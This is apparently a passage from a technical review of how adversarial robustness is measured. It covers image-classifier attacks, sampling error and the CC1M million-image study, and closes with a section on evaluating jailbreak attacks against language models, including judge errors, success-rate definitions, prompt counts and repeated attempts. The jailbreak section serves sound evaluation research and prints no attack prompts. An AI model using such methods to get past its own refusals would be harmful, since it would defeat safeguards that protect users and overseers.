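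A3 uses random weights in its first restart and records those that worked. In later restarts, it draws the correct class's weight from a range mostly of the sign that worked before (for example, −0.5 to 0.1 if negative weights worked). It also sets the weight of one randomly chosen wrong class to 0.8 or −0.8, again based on what worked earlier. The remaining weights stay random, so the starting points still vary.

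On a few models, the successful weights also raised the correct class's score, and on one of these they lowered the score of the class that won. The paper suggests that these models mask their gradients. A fixed rule that always lowered the correct class's score would do badly on them, but A3 can learn the unusual direction if its first restart breaks enough images.

Before each restart, A3 also ranks the images by their margin and discards those furthest from an error. The share it discards grows with each restart, and the remaining images get more steps. To justify this, the paper gives results for five models attacked for up to 2,000 steps. After 100 steps, the images that would eventually break were generally among the 60% closest to an error, and later within the closest 5%.

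The evaluator counts discarded images as robust, so discarding them can't make the robust accuracy too low, but it may make it too high if the attack would have broken some of them later. Because A3 ranks the images against each other, the outcome for one image can also depend on the rest of the test set, which matters when comparing two models image by image.

The savings are smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the supplementary material, A3 used about 11.6 times fewer forward passes and 5.8 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack on four robust CIFAR-10 models. On seven robust ImageNet models, it used 4.5 to 5.7 times fewer forward passes and 2.4 to 2.9 times fewer backward passes. Robust accuracy under A3 was equal to that under AutoAttack or up to 0.14 points lower on all of these models, so the savings didn't weaken the attack. On the most robust of the seven ImageNet models,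 A3 used 4.8 times fewer passes in total. With the same saving on Swin-B, it would need about five days to attack a million CC1M images.

### Constraint relaxation

Pan and colleagues let the attack temporarily exceed the perturbation budget, ε. A search that must stay within ε of the original image can get stuck at a point where every permitted step lowers the loss. If it is allowed to go slightly beyond ε for a few steps, it can sometimes return within the budget at a point where the loss is higher.

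Their attack targets the most probable wrong classes in turn, with 150 steps for each, and adjusts the limit in a cycle of 30 steps. With ε = 8, the first cycle works as follows:

- for 10 steps, each pixel value may move up to 12 from the original;
- for the next 10, the usual limit of 8 applies;
- for one step, the limit is only 4, which pulls the image back towards the original; and
- for the last 9, the limit is 8 again.

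The excess halves with each cycle, so the limits in the second cycle are 10, 8, 6 and 8. At every step, the program also copies the image, forces the copy back within 8 and runs the model on it. Only a success on that copy counts, so the final adversarial example stays within the original budget.

This attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 RobustBench models that Pan and colleagues tested, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. Its advantage was less clear on ImageNet, where AutoAttack did at least as well on two of the 15 models, both among the top three on the leaderboard.

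Luck explains only part of the attack's advantage over AutoAttack. On one CIFAR-10 model, the attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of the runs on the other eight. Repeating AutoAttack would therefore be a slow way to find these adversarial examples, and it would still miss more than half of them.

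Judging by their architectures and AutoAttack figures, these results include the ten CIFAR-10 models that Xie and colleagues tested. The constraint relaxation attack averages fewer than 250 passes per image on these models, yet it gave a lower robust accuracy than PMA+ on nine of the ten. Its robust accuracy was lower than that of the cascade of 17 attacks on five models, equal on one and higher on four. On Mixing, it gave 67.35%, compared with 67.07% for the cascade and 67.91% for PMA+.

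The relaxed limit explains only part of the attack's success. Without it, the attack was 0.12 to 0.27 points weaker on six models and lost its lead over AutoAttack on the three CIFAR-10 models among them, but it was still fast. Much of its speed probably comes from discarding hard images, since after the first restart Pan and colleagues continued only with images already close to being misclassified.

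Judging from the published pass counts, the program appears to discard even more than described. On RWRN-70-16, 70.99% of the images survived. If each had received 150 steps for just one target class, the average over all images would be at least 106 backward passes, but Pan and colleagues report 63. Most surviving images must have received a shorter search. This doesn't undermine the low robust accuracies, but another group working from the description alone may not get the same speed.

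For an ordinary adversarially trained model, constraint relaxation seems to offer the best tradeoff between strength and computation among the attacks compared here. On the five leading ImageNet models, it made 23 to 25 times fewer forward and backward passes in total than AutoAttack. At that rate, attacking a million CC1M images on Swin-B might take about a day, much like PMA, though nobody has published that test. Constraint relaxation also relies entirely on gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack for models whose gradients are misleading. Square Attack's queries account for about half of AutoAttack's passes.

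### Screening without an attack

Some scores estimate robustness without searching for adversarial examples at all. Talluri uses one called the Robustness Diagnostic Index, or RDI, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It looks at the features that the network computes just before its final layer:

RDI = ( d_between − d_within ) / d_between

Here d_between is the average distance between the centres of two classes, and d_within is the average distance of an image from the centre of its own class. If these are 10 and 4, the score is 0.6. The program sets negative scores to zero. A high score means the classes form tight, well-separated groups, so a small change to an image seems less likely to move it into another group.

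The score needs only one forward pass per image, and Talluri computed it from 500 images in about 12 seconds per model. Talluri reports a speed-up of about 30 times, but the comparison is unclear. The text compares those 12 seconds with about 360 for AutoAttack, but the table of running times lists 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest network, so the speed-up there would be about 460 times. Another table lists the 30-times speed-up as relative to PGD.

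The score separated strong models from weak ones well but ranked similar models poorly. For ten CIFAR-10 models, Talluri reports a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack, where 1 means the same order. The printed scores put 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the right order. All three errors were among the four pairs whose robust accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other.

All ten models came from the robustness leaderboard, so the test doesn't show how the score behaves on an undefended network. Such a network can have a robust accuracy of zero even if it separates the classes well on ordinary images, which are the only ones the score uses. Talluri also notes that the score's developers validated it only on convolutional networks. Swin-B and several other leading ImageNet models are transformers, whose features may be arranged quite differently. An evaluator could use the score to decide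 which models to attack first, but would still need to run the attacks.

### More images or a stronger attack?

An evaluator with limited computing time can reduce the sampling error by attacking more images, or the attack gap by using a stronger attack. The two errors are equal when the standard error is the same size as the gap:

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = gap

Solving for the number of images gives

n = p(1 − p) / gap²

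Below this number, sampling error is the larger problem. Above it, the attack gap is larger, and extra images bring less and less benefit.

The table applies the formula to two CIFAR-10 models. It takes the result of the 17-attack cascade as the true robust accuracy, which is 71.00% for RWRN-70-16 and 67.07% for Mixing.

| Attack | Gap, RWRN-70-16 (points) | Images at which errors are equal | Gap, Mixing (points) | Images at which errors are equal |
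|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 2.98 | 230 | 7.89 | 36 |
| PMA | 0.10 | 206,000 | 1.36 | 1,200 |
| AutoAttack | 0.10 | 206,000 | 0.99 | 2,300 |
| PMA+ | 0.05 | 824,000 | 0.84 | 3,100 |

On RWRN-70-16, testing more than a few hundred images adds little if the attack is PGD with cross-entropy. With PMA, using the same number of steps, extra images remain useful up to about 206,000. On Mixing, even with PMA+, the error from the attack is larger than the sampling error once the test set exceeds about 3,100 images.

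The true gaps may be larger than these, because all 17 attacks can miss the same adversarial examples, and larger gaps would reduce the numbers of images. Pan and colleagues' attack gives RWRN-70-16 a slightly lower robust accuracy, 70.99%, which would reduce PMA's number of images from 206,000 to about 170,000. If the true robust accuracy were 70.7%, the number would drop to about 13,000.

To choose between two attacks of different cost, the evaluator can combine both errors:

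total error² = gap² + p(1 − p)/n

PMA takes 100 steps per surviving image and PMA+ takes 1,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that every image takes the full number. Then 100 million steps are enough to run PMA on a million images or PMA+ on 100,000. For RWRN-70-16, the total error would be about 0.11 points with PMA and 0.15 with PMA+, so it is better to run the weaker attack on more images. With a billion steps, the error would be 0.10 with PMA and 0.07 with PMA+, so PMA+ is better. The errors are equal at about 247 million steps.

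For Mixing, PMA+ becomes the better choice at 1.7 million steps, which is enough to attack about 17,000 images with PMA. Evaluators usually don't know which kind of model they are testing, and a stronger attack is safer for an unfamiliar one. A stronger attack is also better for ranking models on the same images, because much of the sampling error cancels out but the attack gaps can still differ between models.

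The evaluator can often avoid the choice by running a fast attack on every image and slower attacks on a random sample of the images that survive. Suppose 71.10% of a million images survive PMA. The evaluator runs the other 16 attacks on 10,000 of the survivors, chosen at random, which takes roughly 4,000 more steps per image. If these attacks break 14 of the 10,000, the corrected robust accuracy is 71.10% × (1 − 0.0014), or 71.00%. The correction has a standard error of about 0.03 points. Combined with the sampling error of the million images, the total standard error is about 0.05 points, half the size of the 0.10-point correction. Running the extra attacks on the sample increases the total number of steps by roughly half, whereas running them on every surviving image would multiply it by about 40.

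## Did testing on a million images change the result?

Robustness dropped a lot on the million web images, and by almost the same amount on a random sample of 10,000 of them. Xie and colleagues interpret the drop as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but their supplementary figures suggest that the kind of image mattered far more than the number.

### Building CC1M

Xie and colleagues started from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a collection of about three million web images with captions. Many of the links had expired and led to placeholder images, so they removed the placeholders first. They then removed images without meaningful content, such as random icons. Finally, they used a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to choose a million of the remaining images.

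LID describes how quickly the number of neighbours around a data point grows with distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid block by eight. In general the factor is 2 to the power of d, where d is the dimension, so we can measure the growth around one point and work out d. A common estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours, where r_k is the largest:

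LID = −1 / ( average of ln( rᵢ / r_k ) )

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of an image are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms average −0.276, so the LID is 3.6. For a second image with distances 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00, the average is −0.039 and the LID is about 25. This image has no neighbour much closer than the others, which is typical of an outlier.

These are distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to describe images. Xie and colleagues computed the embeddings with CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and kept the million images whose LID was closest to the median. The selection therefore favours images typical of CC3M, but not images that look like ImageNet's. Earlier studies had used LID to detect adversarial or low-quality images.

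### Relative robustness

Because the CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, Xie and colleagues use the model's own prediction on the unaltered image in place of the correct class:

relative robustness = the share of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = f(xᵢ) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

On labelled images, relative robustness is never below robust accuracy. If an image counts towards robust accuracy, the model classifies it correctly before and after any permitted change. Its prediction therefore never changes, so the image also counts towards relative robustness.

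Relative robustness also includes images that the model misclassifies in the same way under every permitted change. If a is the ordinary accuracy and s is the share of misclassified images whose wrong class survives the attack, then

relative robustness = robust accuracy + (1 − a)·s

Swin-B classifies 76.22% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack and 54.41% under PMA, so 71% of the images it originally classifies correctly stay correct. Its relative robustness is above 59%, so s, the share of its wrong predictions that stay unchanged under PMA, must be at least 19%. If its relative robustness is only slightly above 59%, its wrong predictions are much easier to change than its correct ones.

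A model that assigns every image to the same class has 100% relative robustness but is useless. A changed prediction also isn't always an error. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, and if an attack changes the prediction for a mongrel from one breed to another, neither prediction is more correct.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses "relative robustness" in a different sense, to mean the effect of a training method on accuracy when the test images differ from the training images.

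### The sample of 10,000

Xie and colleagues ran PMA with 100 steps on the top five models from the RobustBench ImageNet leaderboard. All five had relative robustness above 59% on ImageNet and below 19% on CC1M. The table compares robust accuracy on ImageNet with the results in their supplement for the random sample of CC1M on which they ran AutoAttack. "CS" marks a model with extra convolutional layers at the start.

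| Model | ImageNet robust accuracy, PMA | CC1M sample, PGD with cross-entropy | CC1M sample, PMA | CC1M sample, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 58.65% | 29.46% | 17.40% | 16.64% |
| Swin-L | 57.35% | 20.66% | 16.54% | 16.30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.53% | 20.26% | 16.92% | 16.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L+CS | 55.94% | 22.76% | 18.00% | 17.58% |
| Swin-B | 54.41% | 22.24% | 16.64% | 16.54% |

All five models already have a relative robustness below 19% in the sample. For a relative robustness of 17%, the standard-error formula gives a margin of error of 0.74 points on 10,000 images (1.04 if the sample contained only 5,000) and 0.07 points on a million. Testing on the full million should therefore change each figure by about a point at most, whereas the drop from ImageNet is at least 41 points. Even 100 random CC1M images, with a margin of about 7 points, would have been enough to detect a drop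 that large.

The gap between the attacks also barely depends on test set size. Relative robustness was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy on the full million images, and 3.34 to 12.06 points lower on the sample. The ends of the two ranges differ by about 0.2 points, which sampling error can easily explain because the sample's standard error for these gaps is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points.

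These gaps are wider than on ImageNet, where the same five models had a robust accuracy 1.9 to 8.9 points lower under PMA, because more of the CC1M images can be broken. On ImageNet, PMA broke 20.8% of all images for Swin-L, including those it had already misclassified. PGD broke 2.1 points fewer, so it missed about a tenth of the images that PMA could break. In the CC1M sample, PMA changed the prediction for 83.5% of the images and PGD for 4.1 points fewer, so PGD missed about a twentieth. For all five models, PGD missed a smaller share of the breakable images on CC1M than on ImageNet, so the wider gaps don't show that PGD is less reliable on unfamiliar images.

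The ranking changed too. Swin-L has the second-highest robust accuracy on ImageNet but the lowest relative robustness in the CC1M sample, while ConvNeXt-L+CS moves from fourth to first. The two models differ by 1.46 points in the sample. With 10,000 images, that difference is significant under McNemar's test no matter how many images they disagree on. With 5,000, it is significant if they disagree on fewer than about 1,390, which is likely because even unrelated failures would produce only about 1,430 disagreements. A small sample is therefore enough to establish part of the new ranking. Mixing is second under PMA and third under AutoAttack, so the order of the middle models depends on the attack.

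### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes test images of objects that are entirely absent from the training images from test images of familiar objects in a new context or style, such as a sketch instead of a photograph. CC1M contains both kinds, but most measurements under attack cover only familiar objects.

The largest set of such measurements comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*. They tested 706 models in 60,700 evaluations, some with new kinds of images and others with new kinds of attack. For ImageNet, they used four alternative image sets:

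- ImageNet-V2, a new collection of images for the same thousand classes;
- ImageNet-A, images chosen because a group of ordinary networks often misclassified them;
- ImageNet-R, artistic versions of objects from 200 of the classes; and
- ObjectNet, photographs with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

They also applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. AutoAttack would have taken too long for 80 tests per model, so they used the minimum-margin attack. It gave robust accuracies 0.16 points higher than AutoAttack on average. They drew a random 5,000 images from any alternative ImageNet set that had more than 5,000.

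The results include four of the five models that Xie and colleagues tested on CC1M. In the table, the "shifted" figures give equal weight to the average over the alternative sets and the average over the corruptions. The last two columns show robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classified correctly under attack.

| Model | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, shifted | Surviving share, ImageNet | Surviving share, shifted |
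|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.92% | 45.84% | 59.82% | 23.59% | 76% | 51% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 44.74% | 58.76% | 23.35% | 75% | 52% |
| ConvNeXt-L+CS | 77.00% | 44.05% | 57.82% | 23.09% | 75% | 52% |
| Swin-B | 76.16% | 42.58% | 56.26% | 21.45% | 74% | 50% |

Robust accuracy fell by about 35 points on the alternative sets, none of which contributed more than 5,000 images. Changing the images, without adding more, is therefore enough to cause a drop nearly as large as the one on CC1M.

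The two drops aren't quite comparable, because robust accuracy also falls when the model misclassifies more unaltered images, and those errors can't directly lower relative robustness. If 19% of Swin-B's wrong predictions on shifted images survive the attack, the minimum for ImageNet, its relative robustness on those images would be roughly 21.45% + 0.19 × 57.42%, or 32%. This is well below its figure for ImageNet but about twice that for CC1M, so unfamiliar pictures of familiar objects may explain more than half of the drop in relative robustness. The real share could be quite different if wrong predictions on shifted images survive more or less often than assumed.

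The ImageNet figures in this table are also the best sign that a small test set slightly misled evaluators. They all end in even digits, which fits the 5,000-image RobustBench subset. The robust accuracies are 2.0 to 2.6 points higher than the AutoAttack figures that Xie and colleagues report for the same models. The minimum-margin attack is slightly weaker than AutoAttack, but that probably explains only a few tenths of a point. The subset may be easy, although a difference this large would be unusual for a random draw. Differences in image processing could also contribute. Two points is about a twentieth of the drop on CC1M.

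Robustness on ordinary test images usually predicts robustness on shifted ones. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line for each shift, and for most shifts it explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The relationship was weaker for ImageNet-A, fog, contrast and noise. The slopes are also shallow. For fog on ImageNet, a model that gains 10 points of robust accuracy on ordinary images gains only about one point on foggy ones.

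Extending the lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on ImageNet gives a predicted average of only 43% on the shifted images. This prediction is uncertain because none of the ImageNet models tested was above 60%, far short of the 100% it assumes. But the slopes are shallow, so a modest improvement on the leaderboard is unlikely to bring much robustness on web images.

The four models also keep their ImageNet order on the shifted images, with Swin-L first, but Swin-L is last on the CC1M sample. This suggests that CC1M measures something other than robustness on familiar classes, or that models rank differently by relative robustness than by robust accuracy.

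Li and colleagues also compared the attacks on five other ImageNet models. Robust accuracy was 3.3 to 4.5 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack on ordinary images, and 1.5 to 2.3 points higher on shifted ones. The gap is smaller on shifted images because the models classify far fewer of them correctly, which leaves fewer for an attack to break. PGD missed 11% to 16% of the breakable images in the ordinary set and 9% to 14% in the shifted sets, so the size of the gap mostly depends on how many images are breakable, as it did on CC1M.

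### Does adversarial training make unfamiliar images harder?

All five CC1M models were adversarially trained or built from models that were, which may affect how they handle unfamiliar images even without an attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet, corrupted images and ObjectNet. Compared with ordinary networks, these models kept about the same proportion of their ImageNet accuracy on corrupted images, but a smaller proportion on ObjectNet. The paper attributes the ObjectNet result to the models relying more on cues such as the background, which usually appear with an object but aren't part of it.

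Other results are more favourable to adversarial training. "Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" includes tests on frames from two video collections, where adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy would predict. For the ResNet-50 models, though, this didn't make up for the ordinary accuracy they lost through adversarial training, so they did worse overall than comparable networks without it.

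Three of the five CC1M models come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which compared 55 models on ImageNet and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. The evidence suggests that adversarial training makes some kinds of unfamiliar images harder to classify, but none of these results measures how much this effect contributes to the drop on CC1M.

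### Images outside the thousand classes

A web photograph may show a conference room, a crowd or a celebrity, for which ImageNet has no suitable class, but the model must still assign it one of its thousand classes. Adversarial training teaches the model to keep predicting the correct class when pictures like those in the training set are slightly changed, but not which class to choose when none fits. Li and colleagues deliberately left out classes that weren't in the training set, so their results don't measure how much such pictures affect robustness.

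Pictures like these probably have small margins, with the top two classes close together, so an attack can succeed with a smaller change in the scores. In an invented example, suppose the attack can raise the margin of any image by up to 2, so that only images with margins below −2 survive. If the margins of the ImageNet images are spread evenly between −5 and 0, 60% of them survive. If the margins of the web images are spread evenly between −2.4 and 0, only 17% do. Roughly halving the initial margins is enough to produce a drop like the one on CC1M, even though the attack moves the scores by the same amount in both cases.

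Some evidence supports this explanation. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares ImageNet with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic images such as a cartoon king penguin or a toy cheeseburger. It reports less separation between classes and higher entropy, a measure of uncertainty, on ImageNet-R. These images still belong to ImageNet classes, so images outside those classes may well have even smaller margins.

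Swin-B's results on ImageNet fit the same explanation. At least 19% of its wrong predictions there survive PMA, compared with 16.64% of all its predictions in the CC1M sample. If the true figure is close to 19%, the model's predictions on CC1M images are about as fragile as its mistakes on ImageNet. We would expect this if most CC1M images have no correct class, or if the model doesn't recognise them.

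An evaluator could test this by comparing CC1M images with ImageNet images that have the same initial margin. If the same share of images withstand the attack in both groups, small margins explain the drop. If fewer CC1M images do, the model must also be more sensitive to small changes in unfamiliar images. Measuring the margins takes only one forward pass per image.

### Could the filtering explain it?

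The LID filter probably caused little of the drop, though it could have selected images that are easy to attack. CC1M is about a third of CC3M and has a relative robustness near 17%. For all of CC3M to reach 59%, the minimum for ImageNet, the discarded two thirds would need to average 80%. Expired-link placeholders might be very stable, but they aren't evidence of robustness on ordinary photographs. Most of the other discarded images had an unusual LID, and there's no clear reason why robust models should be so much more stable on those.

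The filter may still have raised or lowered the figures by a few points. It also makes CC1M a non-random sample of the web, and even of CC3M, so the margin of 0.07 points applies only to images that would pass the same filter.

### The CLIP experiment

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Conceptual Captions doesn't match ImageNet, and they tried to address this with an experiment on CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. For each CC1M image, CLIP selected from the 32 captions in that image's batch, so every image had a correct answer.

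Accuracy was 73.74% without an attack. The table shows how it fell as the perturbation budget grew.

| Budget | PGD, cross-entropy | Best rival attack | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 26.22% | 21.32% | 21.16% |
| 2/255 | 13.12% | 9.48% | 9.40% |
| 3/255 | 7.42% | 5.50% | 5.45% |

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of test-set size from that of unfamiliar images, because it has no matching test on ImageNet and no comparison between a small and a large set. Low robustness is also unsurprising, since Xie and colleagues don't describe this CLIP model as adversarially trained.

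CLIP models normally cope well with unfamiliar pictures. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), two CLIP models kept more of their accuracy than standard ImageNet networks on all seven natural variants of ImageNet. The low figures under attack therefore suggest that resistance to natural changes doesn't make a model resistant to adversarial ones. Li and colleagues found the same with two leading methods for handling corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The models were at least 80% accurate on shifted images, but their robust accuracy was 1% or less, even on the ordinary test set.

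A better test would give an adversarially trained version of CLIP the same kind of matching task on ImageNet pictures and web pictures. If its robustness were similar on both, missing classes would be the likely cause of the drop in the original experiment. If its robustness were still much lower on the web pictures, their unfamiliar content or style would be a better explanation.

### What a million images can do

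A very large test set is most useful when models are nearly tied, and the five models are much closer on CC1M than on ImageNet. Under PMA, their robust accuracies on ImageNet span 4.2 points, but their relative robustness in the CC1M sample spans only 1.5. Swin-B leads Swin-L in that sample by 0.10 points, or 10 images in 10,000. That lead is significant only if the two models disagree on at most 26 images, which is hardly possible for two separately trained networks. On a million images, the same lead would be 1,000 images and would be significant with up to 260,000 disagreements. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 277,000 images, so the lead would be significant if their failures overlapped slightly more than chance.

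A million images also make it possible to measure robustness on rare kinds of pictures. If one image in a thousand is of a given kind, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them and a million contains about 1,000. At a relative robustness of 17%, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points with 1,000 images, while ten are too few for a useful estimate. Evaluators could use the captions to group pictures by subject, such as traffic signs or medical equipment. Xie and colleagues report only overall figures for CC1M.

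Overall robust accuracy can hide a serious weakness on a small group of images. Li and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy fell by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9 points for all models. If one image in a thousand had such noise, the 46-point drop would lower the model's overall robust accuracy by less than 0.05 points. Three other versions of the same training method didn't have this weakness, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted it from the method alone.

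A very large test set can also reveal rare failures, but this doesn't matter yet for the CC1M models because the attack can change their predictions on more than 80% of the images. The extra images could still help in studying the attacks. AutoAttack lowered Swin-B's figure by 0.10 points more than PMA did. That difference is about ten images in the sample but would be about 1,000 in the full set, enough to look for a pattern in the images where PMA fails.

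Not needing labels may be a more practical advantage of this kind of test than its size. Relative robustness lets evaluators test a model on unlabelled images from the setting where they plan to use it. Li and colleagues describe another way to use unlabelled images, which estimates robust accuracy from how often pairs of models agree on attacked images. Agreement on the ordinary test set predicted agreement on the shifted images almost perfectly in the two cases they tried, newly collected CIFAR-10 images and noisy images. This suggests that an existing method for estimating ordinary accuracy without labels would also work under attack, at least when the images belong to the known classes.

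In June 2025, Xie and colleagues described their work as the first million-scale white-box evaluation of adversarially trained ImageNet models. Some later studies, such as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* and the work of Torp and colleagues, have used much smaller sets. The earlier study by Li and colleagues probably attacked more images in total than the CC1M evaluation, since 60,700 tests with thousands of images each add up to more than a hundred million. Li and colleagues attacked many kinds of images, so their results are much more useful for understanding why robustness falls.

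## Do the same problems arise with language models?

Tests of language models also suffer from small test sets and weak attacks, with the added problem that the evaluator may misjudge whether an attack succeeded. Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators send the model a set of such requests, often altered by an attack, and report how often it complies.

### From images to prompts

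Most parts of an image test have a counterpart in a language-model test:

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | Image | Prompt containing a harmful request |
| Permitted change | Up to ε per pixel value | No agreed limit |
| Sign of success | Wrong class | Harmful response |
| Who or what checks it | Comparison with the correct class | A judge |
| Reported figure | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |

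A stronger attack lowers robust accuracy and raises the attack success rate, so an attack that misses possible successes makes the measured success rate too low.

Studies define "attack success rate" in different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as the share of responses to attacked prompts that break the rules. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) count a request as a success if any of several responses to it is harmful. If a model answers each request ten times and exactly one of the ten answers is harmful, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

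### Errors made by the judge

Checking a language model's response is harder than checking an adversarial image, because it means judging whether the text is harmful and answers the request. Since people can't read every response in a large test, evaluators usually rely on an automated judge.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three automated judges on eight attacks. They tested each attack with 50 requests on three small open models, for 150 cases per attack. The first judge counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a larger language model with written scoring instructions.

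For one attack, the three judges gave success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Sampling error on 150 cases is at most about 8 points, so it can't explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request in English. Responses like these contain no refusal phrase, so the first judge counts them as successes.

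No judge was always the strictest. For another attack, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the larger language model found 56. Without independent human labels, we can't tell how many of the 56 were real successes.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of judge error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

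measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Adding more prompts would only make the false 14-point difference look more certain.

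An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = ( measured rate − FPR ) / ( TPR − FPR )

For the first model, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, or 50%. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the margin of error 1.67 times as wide. The evaluator needs human labels to estimate the error rates, ideally separately for each model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often labeled a distinctive kind of safe response from one Claude model as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

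The usual rule for comparing attacks on images is that the lowest valid robust accuracy is closest to the truth. Judge error also breaks this rule for language models, because a higher attack success rate may come from a stronger attack or from more false positives by the judge.

One remedy is to give the judge more specific instructions. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for each of 200 questions, with an average of 4.3 items that an answer useful to an attacker would contain. The judge only has to check whether each item is present. This reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%, which roughly halves the typical disagreement.

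Some attacks with claimed success rates above 90% on earlier benchmarks did much worse on this one, where the best attack reached about 30%. Better judging explains part of that drop, but the two percentages also measure different things, because Huang and colleagues changed the questions and the definition of success. They count a response with two of four checklist items as half a success, whereas most earlier benchmarks would count it as either a full success or a failure.

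### How many prompts are enough?

When each prompt gives one yes-or-no result, the binomial margins of error used for images apply to prompts too. Safety tests often use far fewer prompts than image tests use images, so their margins are wider.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attacked language models that grade other models' answers. Maloyan used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and most of the published results pool four tasks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters, models that classify prompts as safe or harmful. Young reports classification accuracies, but the same formula applies.

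| Study | Prompts | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maloyan, one task | 50 | ±12 to 14 |
| Young, newly written prompts | 145 | ±8.2 |
| Maloyan, four tasks pooled | 200 | ±5.5 to 6.9 |
| Young, all prompts | 1,445 | ±2.6 |

The margin of error is widest at a success rate of 50%. With 50 prompts, it is 13.9 points at 50% and 12.0 points at 25%. In Maloyan's pooled results, it is 6.9 points near 50% and 5.5 points at 19.3%. It shrinks much more near zero. On 949 test cases, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports an interval from 12.56% to 17.17% for a success rate of 14.7%, and from 0 to 0.39% for a rate of 0.0%.

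These margins are too wide for many comparisons between models. Maloyan calculates that two separate sets of 50 prompts would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, and two sets of 200 only differences of about 14 or more. In the pooled results, the strongest attack succeeded 45.7% of the time against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus, which is too close for the test to show which model is more robust. Using the same prompts for both models makes smaller differences detectable, as it does with images.

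Huang and colleagues resampled their results and concluded that using more than 200 questions brought diminishing returns. At a success rate of 30%, the margin of error is at most 6.4 points with 200 questions and 4.5 with 400. Whether the smaller margin is worth the extra work depends on how close the attacks' success rates are.

Pooling tasks reduces the margin of error but changes what the figure measures. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of prompts in four tasks, with 50 prompts in each. The pooled rate is 50%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 6.9 points for an equal mix of these four tasks. If the evaluator wants to predict the average over many other tasks, the sample is effectively four tasks, not 200 prompts, and the standard error is about 13 points.

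In Young's results, the most accurate filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, with an interval from 83.4% to 87.1%. But its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on newly written ones. The overall figure is high because about 90% of the prompts were public. With equal numbers of both kinds, overall accuracy would have been about 62%, far below the interval.

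Young suggests that the filters may have been trained on the public prompts. The new prompts also use different kinds of attack, so they may be harder. Testing the filters on new prompts that use the same kinds of attack as the public ones would help separate the two explanations.

### Repeated attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal once and a harmful response the next time. The number of attempts therefore acts as a measure of attack strength, even if the attacker never changes the prompt. If prompt i has a success probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

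1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The attack success rate at k attempts is the average of this value over all prompts. The table shows the rate for three invented models, each with a success rate of 0.1% at one attempt.

| Attempts per prompt | One prompt in 1,000 always succeeds | One prompt in ten has pᵢ = 0.01 | Every prompt has pᵢ = 0.001 |
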